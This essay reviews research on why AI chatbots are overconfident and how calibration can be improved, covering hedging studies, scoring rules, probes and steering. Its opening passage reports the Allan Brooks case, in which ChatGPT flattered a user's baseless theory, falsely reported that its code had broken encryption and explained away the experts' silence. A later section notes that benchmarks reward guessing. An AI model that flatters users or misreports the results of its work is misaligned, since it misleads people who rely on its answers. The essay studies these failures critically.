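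Early on, Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He offered more ideas, and ChatGPT developed them into a framework called "Chronoarithmics", with uses in logistics, astronomy and quantum physics. Brooks hadn't finished high school and had doubts. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

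These reassurances were very weak evidence, because the system had helped to write the theory and would probably have given them whether or not the theory was sound. But small errors in judging such evidence multiply, as they did for the manager with her ten clues. If Brooks had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the theory, and had treated each of 50 reassurances as only 1.2 times as likely if the theory was true as if it was false, he would have ended at about 9 to 1 in favour.

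Brooks also influenced ChatGPT's replies. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so his enthusiasm and the chatbot's own earlier praise made further praise more likely. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, describes chatbots as "improv machines" that keep adding to a scene. By then the scene was about a historic discovery, and advice to get some sleep would not have fit. Brooks relied on ChatGPT's agreement, which built on his own messages, and neither had any independent evidence that the theory worked.

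Brooks also kept believing the theory despite evidence against it. When ChatGPT's programs made little progress in breaking encryption, it falsely reported that they had succeeded. Brooks wrote to security specialists and government agencies, and almost nobody replied, probably because they didn't take his claims seriously. ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so alarming. Some of his friends were excited too, but they had heard about the theory from him, so their support added little independent evidence.

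The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, noticed that it mixed precise technical terms with informal meanings of the same words. Tao saw this as a warning sign, but Brooks lacked the training to recognize it. Tao also observed that chatbots' long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, look rigorous.

Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in developing it. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It answered differently from ChatGPT because it hadn't seen the earlier messages, not because it was a more sceptical model. When the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original conversation and asked for the next reply, both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had. Similarly, separate copies of Mythos 5 recognized evidence of a real system that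 the original had explained away.

Brooks had given Gemini a description, not a proof, so it must have based its verdict mostly on how rarely such claims are true. It might have dismissed a real breakthrough described in the same way. The one person who answered Brooks's messages, a mathematician at a US federal agency, had asked for better evidence, a demonstration that the method worked.

The case is unusually well documented, but one case can't show how common such episodes are. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, while Brooks's own therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks was suing OpenAI by March 2026 (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

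### Does hedging make people ignore good advice?

If confident answers mislead people, developers could make their systems express more doubt. But people might then ignore good advice along with the bad.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, which were right for four of the questions. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

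| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The personal hedges clearly improved people's accuracy, while the effect of the impersonal ones was too small to rule out chance. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones and couldn't show people which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by making people check. People who saw personal hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate whether or not an answer was hedged, which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system.

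People who saw personal hedges were also less keen to use the system again, which is sensible if it is wrong half the time but a drawback if it is nearly always right.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both sides of this trade-off. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic puzzles, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last column, a likelihood ratio, shows how many times more likely people were to follow right advice than wrong advice.

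| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The worry about hedging has some support. Highlighting uncertain words made people less likely to follow both right and wrong advice. If the advice is right 90% of the time, these rates mean that in every 100 disagreements, highlighting would stop people from following about 13 pieces of right advice and only about two pieces of wrong advice. The drop for right advice could be due to chance, but in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, highlighting reliably reduced the share of people who fully adopted good advice from 47% to 30%.

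The reminder was the only change that reliably improved the ratio, and only on the logic puzzles. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message. Brooks's conversations all had such a message at the bottom, stating that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

How a system displays uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays on 192 people answering medical questions. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unmarked words then looked certain. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step led people to check fewer outside sources. The third display gave a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

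Hedges are more useful when they reflect how likely the model is to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested this in a simulation, using people's ratings of answers worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". The simulation kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

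But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look for a better one, as Kim and colleagues' participants could.

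## Where does a model's excess confidence come from, and what reduces it?

Models often state guesses as confidently as facts, although hedges are most useful on the answers a model is likely to get wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

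A model that learns to predict text will make some factual errors even if its training data is accurate. Thousands of documents mention Einstein's birthday, but an obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all, and a model has no pattern to work it out from. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed, which uses the share of items that appear in the sample only once.

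Such a model can still be well calibrated. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it gives each one about 0.3%, which is correct for someone who has no idea. It becomes overconfident when it presents one of those dates as the answer instead of writing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame this on how developers score models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The other guesses, getting 6 right and making 24 false claims. The model that guesses scores 76 and the other scores 70, so a developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

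Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including HLE and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test's designer chooses a confidence threshold $t$ and sets the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

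$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering pays when this is positive, which means that $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, or simply $p > t$.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and −0.2 for one that is 70% sure. The guesser in the example would score 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, and the model that admitted ignorance would still score 70.

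Stating the threshold lets an evaluator check whether a model adapts to it. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy should answer more questions at a threshold of 50% than at 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the most popular tests to adopt this scoring, because a few special tests for false claims have little influence while the other tests keep rewarding guesses.

They support the proposal with proofs but don't test it on a model. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that announcing a penalty achieves little by itself, since the models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. The new scores would have to affect which behaviour developers train and which models they release.

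The argument also explains only part of the problem. Scoring a model on right answers encourages it to guess, but the score doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. A model could guess a birthday, say it was 0.3% sure, and get the same score as if it had claimed to be certain.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made stated confidence count during reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$. Its reward was

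$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01.

Rewarding a good Brier score alone would be dangerous, because a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew were wrong and stating 0% confidence. The combined reward removes this temptation. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

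$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right, $q = p$, and that reward is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it earns nothing for a deliberately wrong one.

Some other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, would fail here. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it punishes uncertainty more heavily. If a right answer also earned a point, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for its honest best guess, so it would do better to give an answer with no chance of being right.

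Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, ECE is the expected calibration error, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

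| Test and training | Right answers | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests: before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests: reward for right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests: combined reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

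The model rewarded only for right answers scored almost exactly as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers, and its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell during training only because it got more questions right. But the model was already badly overconfident before this training, so the reward can't be the original cause of its overconfidence.

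The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, it cut the error by about half. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high, and that the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. Telling the model rewarded only for right answers to do this analysis first lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.03, which rose to 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

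Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with the ordinary reward, the combined reward lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. A further version of the model was first trained on written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. Its calibration error on other subjects fell to 0.18, but its accuracy also fell, from 51% to 44%.

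Anthropic applied a similar principle to actions, using tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. These tasks reduced biased reasoning in Mythos 5. In both cases, the training rewards honesty about a limit as well as success.

### Training a model to be an assistant

A model's internal probabilities are often well calibrated before a developer turns it into an assistant. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not after, according to plots that OpenAI published and Kalai and colleagues reprint.

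*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared two versions each of six open models, one trained only to predict text and the other trained further to follow instructions. The further training raised average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from 68% to 72%, but it also raised the calibration error of the models' internal probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format users normally see raised the error further, to 0.22.

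The harm varied widely between models. With the chat format, calibration error rose from about 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B, but only to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B. Model size and training details evidently matter, so a large loss of calibration isn't inevitable.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations, both involving preference training. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. A language model that learns from these scores will learn to sound confident.

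Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame excess confidence on a process they call "preference collapse". Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A model that always writes A will win more comparisons than one that writes A 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, even though there is no new evidence for A. Xiao and colleagues propose changes to training, which only a developer can make.

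### Extra confidence in its own answers

The chat format also marks who wrote each message, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this affects a model's confidence. They showed the six models a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and they tested all four options both ways.

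| How the model expressed its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of the word "true" | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.26 |

These are averages over the six models. The paper's abstract gives the extra confidence as "up to 26%", meaning percentage points. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. Models often agree with their users, so one might have expected them to trust the user's answer more.

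Some extra confidence in one's own answer is reasonable. If a model gets 73% of four-option questions right, knowing that it chose an option raises the chance that the option is right from 25% to 73%. But in this experiment, the researchers presented every option as the model's reply in the conversation, including the three wrong ones, so being labelled the model's own carried no information about whether an option was right. This setup probably exaggerates the harm compared with ordinary use, where the answer really is the model's. The models were also less well calibrated about their "own" answers on mathematics problems and on questions without a list of options, but the differences were mostly smaller.

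One prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer", which may account for some of the effect.

Given this finding, any user can reduce the model's excess confidence by copying the question and its answer into a new message, as though someone else had written the answer, and asking how likely it is to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, this would reduce the calibration error by the amounts in the table. Gemini had a similar advantage when Allan Brooks described his theory to it, because ChatGPT's earlier praise wasn't part of Gemini's own conversation.

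Presenting answers as the user's instead of the model's own still leaves a lot of overconfidence. A model's confidence in four options should add up to 100%, because exactly one is right. Depending on how the model expressed its confidence, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as its own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also saw no clear separation between the models' confidence in right options and in wrong ones.

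### Signals inside the model

Some researchers argue that a model has better information about its chances of success than its stated confidence reflects. A model represents each stage of its work as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction in those numbers is a weighted sum that rises and falls with some property, such as the confidence the model is about to state. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite.

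In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had a model attempt each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the model's success rate from its internal state before it started to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual success rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

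The model's internal state therefore contained useful information about its chances of answering correctly, but its stated confidence mostly depended on something else. The first probe may only detect that a question is difficult, as Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes may have done. That would still be useful, because stated confidence should be lower on difficult questions.

Miao and Ungar also found that the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that problem-solving interferes with self-assessment. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the model's state before it had written anything, so its written reasoning can't have caused the change. The instruction to solve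 the problem seems to have been enough to cause it.

Their remedy uses the probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then adjusts the model's internal state (a technique called steering) until its stated confidence matches the estimate. On competition mathematics, this cut the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Since steering makes the model state the probe's estimate, a developer could get much the same benefit by showing users that estimate directly. The probe was trained on problems of the same kind, so these results don't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar subject.

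Some evidence suggests that probes can transfer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe for an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. When the model gave an answer 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. On questions from a sports news site outside the training data, the errors were 0.064 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence.

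In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the right answer in its place. In some cases, the model was much less confident in the right answer than it had been in its own wrong one. They compared the model's internal activity in the two versions to find what had raised its confidence in the wrong answer.

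A small group of components in the middle and later parts of each model accounted for most of the difference. Seven of the ten most important components were the same across all three sets of questions in Llama 3.2 3B, and eight of the ten were the same in Qwen2.5-3B. Cutting less than 1% of the connections in a model removed about three quarters of its internal preference for high ratings over low ones. These components responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

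Zhao and colleagues then weakened the signal from the top ten components. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.2 3B for PopQA, a test of facts ranging from famous to obscure.

| Strength of the adjustment | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

The stronger adjustment gave better calibration but a worse Brier score, which suggests it made the model's confidence less informative. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, very close to the scores in the last row. The benefits were also smaller on MMLU, where the best settings cut the calibration error by 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

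Steering requires access to a model's internals, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply it themselves. Both groups studied small models, and larger ones may represent confidence differently.

### Alternatives the model hasn't considered

People become less overconfident when they consider other possible answers before they decide. Psychologists call one version of this strategy "consider the opposite". In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tried a similar approach with nine models. Each model answered factual questions in its own words, and also by choosing between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had written. The questions came from datasets including SimpleQA, which is deliberately hard, and TriviaQA, which is much easier.

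| Model and test | Right answers: own words | Right answers: options | ECE: own words | ECE: options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% | 96% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

Most of the drop in GPT-4o's overconfidence on SimpleQA came from more accurate answers rather than lower confidence. The right answer was always among the options, so even a random guess had a 25% chance of being correct. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every level of confidence, the figures imply that its average confidence was roughly 80% without the options and no more than 77% with them. Its accuracy rose by 38 points, to about the level of confidence it had stated without the options.

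On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's calibration became slightly worse. Chhikara suggests that the options made the model too confident on questions that were already easy, but overconfidence can explain only part of the calibration error of 0.083. A model that gets nearly 96% of questions right can't be overconfident by more than about 4 points on average, so GPT-4o must also have been underconfident on some answers, which is common on easy questions.

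The answer options also discouraged abstention. GPT-4o left 8% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when it had to respond in its own words, but almost none when it could choose from a list.

Users can't apply this remedy as Chhikara tested it, because they would need to know the right answer to put it on the list. A model could write its own list of alternatives, but it might leave out the right answer. The prompts that Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed from research on people are closer to what a user could do, since they made models come up with contrary cases themselves. They also helped models with extended reasoning find more rules.

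### Errors a model makes every time

All these remedies need a signal that a particular answer is likely to be wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied which signals a model learns to use. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering and answered without written reasoning.

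The training appeared to work very well. On topics held out of training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was originally 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers now read confidence from a trained probe instead of asking the models for a number.

They then compared the trained confidence with two properties of each answer. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency was how far the model concentrated its probability on one option, whether or not that option was right:

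$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always chooses the same option. A model that gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

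The table shows how closely the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed each property.

| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, tested on other medical topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, tested on similar arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model was far too confident on many of the medical questions. Its true accuracy on these was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing.

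When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and general science, the models' confidence followed consistency there too. Across all the questions, confidence tended to be closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training data, and closer to consistency when it didn't. The models learned to use consistency early in training, and this transferred to every subject. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions similar to their training questions.

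Yax and colleagues compare the second skill to that of an outside observer. Someone who has seen a doctor's results may know that she often misreads a certain kind of scan, even though she feels sure each time. Those results don't show how well she reads other kinds of scan. Similarly, a model can learn from graded answers that it does badly on one type of question, but this teaches it little about other types.

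Without such experience, the model has to rely on how firmly it favours an answer. Its training data contain common misconceptions as well as facts, and the model may favour both equally firmly. If it gives a true answer and a false one with the same consistency, any rule based on consistency will assign them the same confidence.

Better average calibration wouldn't be enough to show users which answers are wrong. A model that gave its overall accuracy in an unfamiliar subject as its confidence in every answer would have no calibration error, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The model would also need graded answers from that subject to learn its accuracy.

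This helps to explain why Damani and colleagues' training worked much better on HotpotQA than elsewhere. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating its true chance of being right, but it can't supply information that the model lacks. Penalties for wrong answers have the same limitation. A model with a firm misconception will answer even when the threshold is 90%, and lose nine points, because it has no sign that it should abstain. Moving the answer into a user's message may not help either, since the same misconception may lead the model to judge the answer correct.

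The finding may not apply fully to the strongest current systems, because the models in the study were small and couldn't reason before answering. A model that works through a problem may find a contradiction it would have missed in a quick answer, and one that can search may find evidence against its answer.

Information beyond a model's first answer can reduce its excess confidence. Asking the same model again doesn't provide this, because it will repeat a consistent error. A second model may help if it learned from different data, but if the two models learned the same error, they will both repeat it. Developers can also collect graded answers in the subjects where people will use the model. This provides the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential for skilled intuition. Grading is practical for arithmetic and many medical questions, but much harder for a ten-year political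 forecast, because the first grades would arrive long after people had stopped using the model.
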